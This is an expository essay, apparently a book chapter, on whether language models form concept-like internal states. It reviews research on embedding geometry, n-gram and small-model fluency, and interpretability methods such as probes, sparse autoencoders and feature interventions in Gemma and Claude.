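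The same shapes appeared in the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights, when it processed phrases such as "The month of the year is January". For 48 US states, the leading patterns in both the word embeddings and Gemma varied gradually across the map. This helps explain why other researchers could extract maps and timelines from large models.

Unlike the other months, "May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings, because "may" is also a verb and one vector represents both. Gemma shows the same distortion when it is given only the name of the month. When it is given "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. A model can therefore separate a word's senses even with a fixed vector for the word's form, contrary to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about "bat" required.

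Some of the structure in Gemma reflected how text is split into tokens rather than time or place. The strongest pattern among the U.S. states separated two-token names, such as "New York" and "West Virginia", from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left this pattern out of their comparison. Years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar internal representations, because Gemma reads each digit as a separate token. In Saussure's terms, these similarities belong to the signifier. A shape inside a model can therefore reflect either spelling or meaning, and researchers have to check which.

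Strictly speaking, the theory applies only to word embeddings. Gemma learned by predicting tokens, so the same shapes could have a different cause in Gemma. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated patterns, which makes a common cause plausible.

### Why the circle survives missing data

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on passages that mention several months together, such as lists and date ranges. They set the association between every pair of months to chance level in the finished table, and a thousand-dimensional embedding still put the months in a circle in the right order. They describe this test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, which would have been more drastic, but they deleted no sentences.

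Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more with "August". The time of year acts as a latent variable, which doesn't appear in the table but affects many of its entries. If each word is most frequent at one time of year and becomes less frequent away from it, the PMI of two seasonal words depends only on how far apart their peaks are. The symmetry therefore follows from the latent variable.

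We can see the effect by adding four words to the season table, "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", and giving each the same associations as its season. This leaves the seasons where they were, 0.67 from the centre. If we then set all 16 associations among the season names to 0, "winter" has no direct connection with "spring" or "summer", but it still has an association of 1 with "ski" and 0.4 with "blossom". Recalculating the leading eigenvectors puts the seasons back in calendar order on a smaller circle, 0.45 from the centre.

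In a real vocabulary the effect is stronger, because the eigenvalues for the time of year grow with the number of seasonal words. Erasing the associations among the twelve months changes only 144 entries in a table of 625 million. Karkada and colleagues also tried a much smaller table of the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The circle disappeared when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which shows that a few extra words are not enough unless they vary with the season.

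The same thing happens with analogies. Word embeddings are known for arithmetic such as "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen". Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the analogies still worked after researchers removed every sentence containing a pair of the words involved.

These results count against one version of the view that models contain only word associations. The vector for "December" is close to the vector for "January" even when the table has no information about those two words together, because both words have similar positions in a pattern across hundreds of other words. The vector is therefore more than a record of the words that "December" occurs with. The results also support Ilya Sutskever's claim that compressing statistics well means recovering what produced them, at least in this case. The seasons affect what people write about, and a compressed table of word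 counts contains a recognisable trace of them.

### Categories within categories

Much of what people infer about spaniels depends on knowing that a spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain how such "is-a" relations could appear in word vectors. They use the WordNet database to define these relations. Their main assumption is that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism".

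We can illustrate the result by arranging the numbers from the season table as a family tree. Suppose "flower" and "tree", both plants, have an association of 0.4, as do "bird" and "fish", both animals. Every plant has an association of 0.1 with every animal, and every word has an association of 1 with itself. The largest eigenvalue is 1.6, for the pattern that treats all four words alike. The next largest is 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2, for the contrast between plants and animals. The smallest is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, for both the contrast between flower and tree and the contrast between bird and fish. The same three values that produced a circle for the seasons here produce a division into plants and animals, then a finer division within each.

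Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for any regular tree in which every category divides into the same number of subcategories, as long as associations are positive and shrink with distance. In Wikipedia, the average association shrinks roughly exponentially, by about 71 per cent with each step through the hierarchy, according to their fitted values.

For their tests, they started with 17,566 WordNet nouns that Gemma 2B, another Google model, reads as single tokens, and kept the 11,735 with a clear main sense. From these they sampled trees of 15 words, in which one general word divides into two categories, then four, then eight specific words. They took up to 5,000 trees for each general word and compared the leading eigenvectors with those the theory predicted. In both word2vec-style embeddings and Gemma, the match was substantially better than when they shuffled the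 words.

The vectors they took from Gemma are the ones it uses to convert its final internal state into a probability for each token. Each token has one such vector, whatever the context, so these vectors are much more like word embeddings than like the states Gemma computes as it reads a sentence. The test is good evidence that a hierarchy of categories is present in Gemma's vocabulary, but weaker evidence about what happens when Gemma reads a story about a spaniel. Filtering out ambiguous words also removed cases where word counts combine different senses of the same word.

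Distance in the hierarchy is also the same in both directions, so it captures only part of the "is-a" relation, which runs from the specific word to the general one. The leading eigenvector gives some indication of direction because it varies with how general a word is, but this variation was slight in Nava and Wyart's example with organisms.

Kiho Park and colleagues had argued that a model should represent "bird" as its representation of "animal" plus a separate part at right angles to it. The model could then switch from "bird" to "fish" without changing the "animal" part. They found roughly this arrangement in Gemma. In their most important result for the debate about concepts, Nava and Wyart calculated vectors from their fitted curve alone, without a language model, and got nearly the same right angles. Finding the arrangement in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model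 has a special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

### From word pairs to next-token prediction

A language model learns from long contexts, which makes it harder to explain its internal structure by counting. Counting requires repetition, and a context of a thousand tokens will almost never occur twice. During training, each such context has a single right answer. If a long story about a whippet continues with "ran" and one about a spaniel continues with "bolted", training treats these only as two different answers. Research on image classifiers suggests that long training on separate answers of this kind should leave every answer equally far from every other, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that cars would be no closer to trucks than to dogs.

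*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with small transformers and three artificial languages. In the simplest, the model read an arbitrary number, a colour and a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and had to answer RED_CIRCLE. The scoring treated the eight possible answers as unrelated, so RED_CIRCLE was no closer to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR. Even so, after 30 passes through the 800 examples, the models' internal states were more similar for examples that shared a colour or shape. After 10,000 passes, most of this structure had given way to the equal distances that the theory predicts. The results were similar for the two more complicated languages, one with simple sentences and one with nested phrases, although some smaller models kept more of the structure with nested phrases.

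The early structure can arise because examples share words even when they don't share answers. "Dark red" appears with both circles and squares, so adjusting its vector for one example also changes the model's state for the others that contain it. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a much simpler model without attention, and proved that under certain conditions its first training step already favours this kind of similarity.

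It isn't clear which phase a large language model is in. Developers usually train a model on most of its text only once, which might keep it in the early phase, but Zhao and colleagues leave this question for future work. They also point out that short contexts recur with different continuations, so ordinary counting could still contribute. But their experiments show that this kind of structure can appear without repeated contexts.

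Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a more ambitious result about next-token prediction. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as topic, tense and sentiment, produce both a context and the token that follows it. Under certain conditions, the model's final vector for a context *x* is then approximately

**f**(*x*) ≈ **A** · [log *p*(*z*₁ | *x*); …; log *p*(*zₗ* | *x*)] + **b**.

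The list in brackets contains the logarithm of the probability, given the context, of every value of every concept *z*. The matrix **A** and the vector **b** are the same for all contexts. Each value of each concept therefore has its own direction in the model's internal space, and the model's state depends on how probable that value is. If this is right, researchers could recover the probabilities of individual concepts by undoing this transformation, which Liu and colleagues try to do with several families of models.

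The conditions do a lot of work:

- The tokens' output vectors must be varied enough to cover the whole space.
- The context must leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- The probabilities of the concepts must differ very little from one next token to another.

The requirement that contexts leave almost no doubt is reasonable for a long article but not for a two-word prompt. The requirement about next tokens is harder to accept. Liu and colleagues argue that each token relates to only a few concepts, but "bark" and "meow" surely differ a good deal as evidence of which animal is present.

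A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes that concepts generate text, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* also does. The theorem describes how a well-trained model would represent such concepts, so it is not independent evidence that anything in the text required them.

### What text leaves undetermined

By contrast, some mathematical results suggest that no amount of text can teach some things. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that has only strings of symbols but can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Real text provides this information in a more limited form. For example, programmers write tests that assert two things are equal, and a sentence such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" makes a similar assertion.

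If each expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can succeed completely. In arithmetic, for example, "2+6" equals 8 in any formula. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string on the list with the same value. Two expressions then have the same representation exactly when they have the same value. This method doesn't reveal what 8 is, but it gives "2+6", "4+4" and "8" the same representation.

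The method fails for some languages in which the value of an expression depends on its context, as the value of *x* does in a computer program. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of such languages and prove that no single procedure can recover the values for all of them. The languages differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner can check whether 1 is less than M, whether 2 is, and so on. If M is infinite, the answer is always yes, but no finite number of checks can establish this.

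Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code. English has expressions whose value depends on context, including every pronoun. But their learner has to be right in every case, for every language in a family they designed to be difficult. People don't meet that standard either, so failing it doesn't show that a learner has no concepts.

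An experimental follow-up, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Language models trained only on expressions from an artificial logic learned to evaluate and compare them consistently when each expression had a fixed value. They did substantially worse when the only change was that values depended on context.

A later proof by Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen (2022) is more encouraging. It concerns entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. People tend not to say things they have just implied. After "Rex is a spaniel", adding "Rex is a dog" is redundant, but after "Rex is a dog", adding "Rex is a spaniel" gives new information. Entailment therefore affects which sentences follow which, and their order matters, unlike in a simple count of nearby words. The proof shows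 that one could recover entailment from a model that had learned the probabilities of text perfectly, if the text came from speakers who followed such principles exactly. No real model or speaker meets these conditions, but the result shows that text can contain information about inference that isn't obvious from word counts.

Cheng and Cotterell ask instead how well anyone could work out what a speaker intended from the words alone. They write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, and divide up the uncertainty as follows:

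H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the meaning once we have the words. On the right, H(M | U, C) is the part that would remain if we also had the context, and I(M; C | U) is the part that the context would resolve. Cheng and Cotterell use an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to ask for a slab. Suppose the shout is a request half the time and a warning the other half. A system that has only the word can be right at most half the time, however much text it has learned from. Cheng and Cotterell prove general limits of this kind, and their experiments with artificial languages, Mandarin sentences that leave out pronouns, and descriptions of colours support these results.

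The limits apply to any system that has only the utterance, including a person who reads "Slab!" in a transcript, and we wouldn't conclude that this person lacks the concept SLAB. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a chatbot normally has access to that. It still has no access to facts the text never mentions, such as who is standing under the crane. This limits how well it can understand what particular speakers mean, but has little bearing on whether a model needs concept-like states to write fluently.

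### Structure and use

Word statistics can give a model's vectors concept-like structure, although some sceptics treat statistics and concepts as rival explanations of what a model contains. The calendar circle, for example, comes from word counts and has some of the relations that a concept of the calendar requires. Titus's argument from statistical sensitivity counts against concepts only if the statistics don't produce concept-like states, and Karkada and colleagues show how they could.

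But the same mathematics makes the circle poor evidence that a model uses anything like a concept. The embeddings that Karkada and colleagues calculated from Wikipedia contain the circle but cannot write a sentence. If any system that compresses word counts will have such a circle, finding one in Gemma doesn't show whether Gemma uses it to work out, for example, which month comes five months after November. So far, the circle meets only the requirement of carrying information.

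Nava and Wyart conclude that such geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". This is clearly right for embeddings calculated from a table, but it goes beyond their evidence for language models. Training changes a model's weights only to improve its predictions, so it may have kept or sharpened a structure because that structure improved them. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask a model which month comes five months after November, move its state for November to March's place on the circle, and see whether the answer changed from April to August.

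## How far simpler text generators get

One way to test whether fluency requires concept-like states is to build text generators that plainly lack them and see how fluent their output is. A table of word counts is a good place to start because its builder knows exactly what it contains.

### Shannon's approximations to English

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, printed a series of samples that look more and more like English. Letters drawn at random gave "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When each letter depended on the two before it, the result was almost pronounceable: "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". Shannon then used whole words, each depending only on the word before, and got a sample that begins "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character".

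Anyone can produce such text with a book by writing down a word from a random page, opening the book somewhere else, reading until the same word appears, and writing down the word that follows it.

Programs that do this with counts are called n-gram models, after the n-gram, a run of *n* words. They estimate the probability of the next word as

P(next word | last *n* − 1 words) = count(last *n* − 1 words, then next word) / count(last *n* − 1 words).

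An *n*-gram model predicts each word from only the previous *n* − 1 words, using counts from a body of text. If "dog began to" occurs 1,000 times and "bark" follows it 300 times, the model gives "bark" a probability of 0.3. Like Block's look-up machine, it has unconnected entries for "dog began to" and "hound began to", so it fails the test of recurrence. Any fluency it achieves is therefore achieved without an internal counterpart of DOG.

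Shannon noticed that his samples stayed coherent over about twice the range of context he had used to generate them. Longer contexts might extend that range, but most long contexts never occur in any corpus because the number of possible passages grows so fast with length. The program then has no counts from which to predict the next word. The usual remedy is backoff, in which the program drops the earliest word of the context and tries again until it finds a match. This discards the distant words that the longer context was meant to include.

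Short samples can also seem better than they are. People confided in ELIZA, which only spotted keywords, because they supplied the meaning themselves.

### Chomsky's objection

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that statistics of this kind could not even capture grammar. He compared two sentences:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Presumably nobody had ever used either sentence, or any part of one, so he thought a statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds. Yet only the first is grammatical, even though it is nonsense.

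Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that this argument assumes a model must give zero probability to anything missing from its training text. Statisticians already had methods that reserve some probability for unseen events, and I. J. Good had published one, which he owed partly to Alan Turing, in 1953. Pereira tried Chomsky's sentences on a simple model trained on newspaper text. It sorts words into 16 hidden classes and calculates the probability that word *y* follows word *x* as

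p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*y* | *c*) p(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the classes *c*. The first sentence came out about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this model needs about 320,000 probabilities, whereas a full table of word pairs needs 100 million. It needs fewer because words share classes. The whole vocabulary has only 16 classes, so they are probably close to parts of speech. Unlike an entry in a count table, which covers one pair of words, a class recurs across many words, but it is more like ADJECTIVE than GREEN.

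Jon Sprouse and colleagues report that even a model based on three-word sequences gives the original order about 38 times the probability of the other, but they deny that a theory of grammar could be based on the probability of word strings. They have a point, because probability also depends on what people want to say. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", which they attribute to how seldom people write about several moons. We therefore shouldn't expect any single probability cut-off to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A fairer test compares two versions of the same message, such as "The moons emerge" and "The moons emerges".

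Chomsky's nonsense sentence later inspired a test of this kind. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", a model might prefer "bark" to "barks" just because parks don't bark. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava and colleagues removed such clues by replacing the content words at random, producing sentences like "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy bark". The networks they tested, which were of an older type than transformers, did worse on these sentences. But *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) explains that they did better than they would have if they had relied only on which words go together.

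Millière and Buckner describe more recent networks whose training text contained only sentences with the subject next to the verb. These networks still made the two agree in new sentences with many words in between, which they could not have learned by counting neighbouring words. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the inference that today's models must share the limits of n-gram models because both learn from strings of words. They compare it to citing the Wright brothers' early flights as proof that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. Chomsky's argument works against raw counts but not against statistical models in general.

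### Counting trillions of tokens

Raw counts might still do better with far more text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens, about as much text as developers were then using to train large neural models. A table of every sequence would be far too big, since the 5-grams alone from a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues instead sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them in milliseconds. To predict a token, it finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the corpus and counts the tokens that follow it there.

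They measured its accuracy with a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. The program gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, this rose above 75 per cent. The program was good at finishing words like "hippopotamus" and phrases like "born in", but bad at supplying facts, such as how a name begins.

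Liu and colleagues also combined these predictions with those of neural models. The combination predicted human text better than the neural model alone, even when that model was Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. But in preliminary experiments the combination seemed no better at writing, and possibly worse, because the counts sometimes produced a completely irrelevant token and the text then went off topic. When a program predicts human text, a mistake affects only one token, because the next prediction is based on the correct words, but when it writes, each mistake becomes part of the context for everything that comes after.

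Used alone, the program would have a different problem. Once the last few tokens matched only one place in the corpus, it would copy that document to its end, because the only possible next token would be the one that followed there, and the longer string would again match only that place. A story about a whippet in Leeds could turn into somebody else's story about a spaniel in Ohio after the words "slipped its lead and". Each sentence would be fluent because a person wrote it, but the continuation would not fit the beginning.

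### Matching predictions one at a time

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how often simple counts agree with a transformer's predictions. The main experiments used a model with 160 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. For each of the model's predictions, Nguyen searched 378 rules for the closest match. Each rule uses up to seven of the preceding tokens, and for each token it either keeps it, drops it, or allows any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog".

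For each token, Nguyen looked at the model's prediction and then chose the count-based rule that came closest to it. The chosen rule gave the same most likely token as the model for 78 or 79 per cent of tokens in unseen stories, depending on how Nguyen measured closeness, and for 68 per cent in Wikipedia. A single fixed rule, which always uses the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model only 56.7 per cent of the time. A generator made of these rules would need a way to choose among them without seeing the model's prediction, and that choice might depend on what the story is about. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the model's predictions and not an explanation.

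Matching the model's predictions 78 per cent of the time still falls well short of what a coherent story needs. The test stories averaged about 220 tokens, so the best rules' predictions differed from the model's nearly 50 times per story on average. Many of the matches must be on easy tokens, such as "time" after "Once upon a". A few mismatches are enough to spoil the plot if they involve the speaker's name or the dog's hiding place.

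*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers learn arbitrary n-gram probabilities less well than methods that simply count. This suggests that their success with real text depends on regularities they can reuse, although those regularities need not be concepts.

### Small models that tell stories

The children's stories in Nguyen's experiments came from *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023). At the time, language models with around 125 million weights could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. Eldan and Li wondered whether the obstacle was English itself or the wide range of subjects in the training text. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. To keep the stories varied, they included in each request a verb, a noun and an adjective chosen at random from about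 1,500 basic words.

They then trained models with between about 1 million and 80 million weights on these stories. Each model wrote ten endings for each of about 50 story openings, and GPT-4 marked the endings out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The marks for plot come from a version of the experiment in which the models wrote stories to instructions. These are the results for models with eight layers, with GPT-4's own stories for comparison:

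| Numbers in each vector | Grammar | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| 128 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 6.16 |
| 256 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 7.23 |
| 512 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 7.26 |
| 768 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.26 |

The smallest of these models got 70 per cent of GPT-4's mark for grammar but only 45 per cent of its mark for consistency. Doubling the length of the vectors raised consistency by 2.65 points and grammar by 1.09. Plot improved little once the vectors reached 256 numbers, and its mark was still well short of GPT-4's. Grammar therefore comes first as the models grow, followed by consistency and then plot, but the abilities overlap a good deal. The marks are rough, since GPT-4 was grading imitations of stories it had helped to write, and a 7 for grammar may not be worth the same as a 7 for plot.

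In one story opening, Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and she is stuck. A model with 2.5 million weights had a park ranger help her, after which they "started to climb up the ladder. When they reached the bottom", Lucy was happy. The grammar is fine, but the continuation is inconsistent with where Lucy is. In another opening, Alice and Jack meet a girl who says she is Jane and asks their names. A model with four layers had Alice reply, "I'm Alice and this is Jack." A model with a single layer had Jack say, "I'm Jane", yet it correctly had a tired Alice go to bed. Eldan and Li concluded that consistency with the context depends more on the number of layers, while factual knowledge depends more on the length of the vectors.

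Eldan and Li compared these models' stories with the training text and found little sign of memorisation. The training text contains about 480 million tokens, nearly 200 for each weight in the 2.5-million-weight model, so that model could not have stored it all word for word.

Context length also matters. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built a relatively simple generator in which they could vary the context length separately from how much the generator can store. Their "tree-gram" combines neighbouring tokens, then repeatedly combines the results until a single state covers the whole context. Trained on TinyStories, it produced text that was coherent only from word to word with a window of 3 tokens, and coherent sentences with a window of 32. With contexts of up to about 8 tokens, it predicted about as well as the best models given the same context. Deep transformers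 did better with longer contexts, though Das and colleagues note that better training might narrow the gap.

### What models learn first

A similar order appears as a single model trains. Early on, the predictions of Nguyen's model were closest to those of rules that use very little context. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer and kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. In Eldan and Li's models, grammar scores levelled off before scores for consistency and creativity.

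Larger models learn grammar earlier than some kinds of meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested phrases such as "let alone". A reader of "He can't walk, let alone run" should infer that running is harder than walking. During the training of Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, accuracy peaked much earlier on the form of such phrases than on their meaning. Scores on two broader tests, BLiMP and COMPS, also levelled off well before the model did better than chance on the meaning of these phrases.

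BLiMP tests grammar, while COMPS tests whether a model knows which properties belong to which things, which is close to knowing that dogs bark. Performance on COMPS plateaued early, which counts against the simple view that models learn grammar first and anything conceptual much later. Models were late to learn an inference that depends on both the construction and the things it compares.

Language models don't finish learning particular facts at any clear point. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned and forgot facts throughout training, and that the share of facts learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps. The models forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in one stretch of training.

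The order in which abilities appear is still weak evidence about how much internal structure each one needs. Models may learn grammar first simply because almost every English sentence provides examples of it, while "let alone" is fairly rare. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) supports this possibility. It identified three phases in how models learn to compare entities, and controlled experiments showed that the mix of training data determines which phases appear and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights.

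### What small size leaves open

The count tables and the small transformers both suggest that local grammaticality requires a simpler system than coherence over a longer passage. The stories are only two or three paragraphs long, so a full page would be a harder test. The count tables are clearer evidence about concepts because we know they have no state common to "dog" and "hound", so their output shows how fluent a system can be without one. We don't know whether a transformer with 2.5 million weights has such a state. It might have a simple one for DOG and still lose track of a ladder in a story.

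Eldan and Li found that individual units in their smallest models tended to respond to words that share a clear role in the sentence. The stories also cover a small range of things, such as dogs, parks and hot chocolate, so a few million weights may be more than enough to represent the concepts they need.

Small models may be more likely to use shared states for different words, much as Block's machine would be more likely to handle similar sentences together if its storage were limited. The models in these experiments had a vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens, far too many for each to have its own fully independent direction in a space of 128 dimensions. But the overlap between "dog" and "puppy" might reflect only that both are nouns that often follow "the".

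## What is found inside trained models

Researchers can't tell from a model's stories whether it has a shared state for "dog" and "puppy", but they might be able to tell from its internal states, because with access to the model they can read every number it computes. They can also change those numbers and let the model go on writing. How the text changes can help show whether fluency requires concept-like states. If they change a state for DOG, the text might become ungrammatical, or it might stay fluent and be about a cat.

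### Reading a state

The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *wₙhₙ*)

The *h*s are the numbers in the vector, the *w*s are the weights, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples, and a result above 0.5 counts as a detection.

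The choice of examples matters, because a probe for ambition could succeed just by detecting the word "ambitious". Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to prevent this. They took sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books, and had GPT-4o write pairs of new sentences with the same structure, one that implied ambition and one that didn't. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. They ran the sentences through Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, and trained a separate probe on the final token's state in each of its 32 layers.

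The probes scored well above chance at every layer, but a probe trained on the initial embeddings did little better than guessing. The layers must therefore have assembled the information about ambition from the rest of the sentence. In a longer story, the probe's output rose when new words implied ambition and fell once the story moved on.

A probe with enough weights could also learn to recognise ambition even if the model had not. One check is to scramble the labels or the input, which should make the probe's accuracy collapse. Another is to make the probe smaller, so that it can learn less on its own. Abdelwahab and colleagues' probes still had good accuracy with fewer than 80 weights instead of 4,096.

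Even a careful probe shows only that information is present, and it may not be the information the researcher was looking for. Millière and Buckner describe probes that Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have been detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

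Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) used probes to read real-world locations and dates from language models. But word counts alone can produce maps and timelines, so these results don't show that a model uses the information when it writes.

### Changing a state

To test whether a model uses a property, an experimenter has to change that property inside the model. Experimenters usually erase the property by removing the part of the vector that encodes it, strengthen it by adding more of that part, or swap it for another property. When Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT, for example, its verbs agreed with their subjects less often.

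The best-known intervention on a model's internal representation of a world involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. As Millière and Buckner recount, researchers could then read the board's state from the model's internal vectors, and Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) did so with linear probes. When the experimenters flipped the model's encoding of a square, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board.

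Othello-GPT therefore passes the tests of information and use for something that its training text never describes. It is less clear how it works out the board. Later research, including work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), suggests that it combines many local rules instead of following one consistent procedure, and that it predicts well even though some of the rules conflict. There is no evidence that it plays out future moves on its internal board.

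In Othello-GPT, a bag of heuristics seems to produce an internal representation of the board, which then affects the model's move. A model that relies on many unconnected rules may therefore still have concept-like states. However, successful prediction doesn't prove that a model has learned the underlying law, even in a game with a few strict rules.

Othello is also an unusually favourable case for finding internal counterparts. Whether a move is legal depends on the exact positions of discs across the board, whereas a sentence about a dog can be acceptable even if the writer has forgotten where the dog was.

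### Extracting features

A probe can only find a property that somebody has thought to look for. Inspecting individual neurons doesn't solve this problem, because a typical neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons, which it shares with other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions:

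**h** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *fₘ***dₘ**

Here **h** is the model's vector, each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction in the current text. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the vector has numbers, but training pushes almost all the strengths to zero for any one piece of text. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. They label a feature by looking at the passages in which it is strongest. If those passages mention spaniels, kennels and "the puppy next door", the label might be "dogs".

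A feature's label is a guess about what information the feature carries. A feature might be most active in passages about dogs and more weakly active in passages about something else. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders don't let researchers specify a concept in advance, that training one can take more than a billion examples, and that it isn't guaranteed to separate concepts cleanly. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers still have to change the feature and check the effect on the model's output.

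In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They trained a replacement with 30 million features for part of the model, and traced which features strengthened which others on the way to an answer. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the same features in the original model.

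### Dallas and the opposite of "small"

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly continued with "Austin". The traces contained two routes to this answer. One was a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The other went through Texas, with features for Dallas strengthening features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

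Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then output "Sacramento", so the same procedure for finding a capital seems to work with either state's features. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the procedure works somewhat more readily with states.

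In the experiment that bears most directly on signifiers and signifieds, a model was prompted for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The word forms differed, but the three prompts activated many of the same features for smallness, opposites and largeness, along with separate features for the language of the answer. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified traces, which keep the features that had a substantial influence on the answer.

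Lindsey and colleagues could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", Claude produced a synonym of "small" in the right language, although the new features came from an English prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it produced the opposite of "hot". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer without changing the rest. The synonym edit required setting the new features to six times their normal strength, which put the model far from its natural state.

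These results are evidence that tokens point to a shared store of meanings, since "small", *petit* and 小 lead to overlapping internal states, and the model can produce different words from those states. English is privileged, though, because some of the shared features connect more directly to English words. Features near the model's input and output are more language-specific than those in the middle.

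Lindsey and colleagues also found recurrence in arithmetic. One feature responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. It was active in plain sums such as 36 + 59, in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The feature helped it add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998. Few people have a concept for sums of this kind, so a state can recur in very different contexts without matching a human concept.

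Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The examples establish that Claude sometimes works through concept-like intermediate states, but not how often.

### States that a model can put into words

A newer method gives a broader picture. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer they calculated

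*J* = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer).

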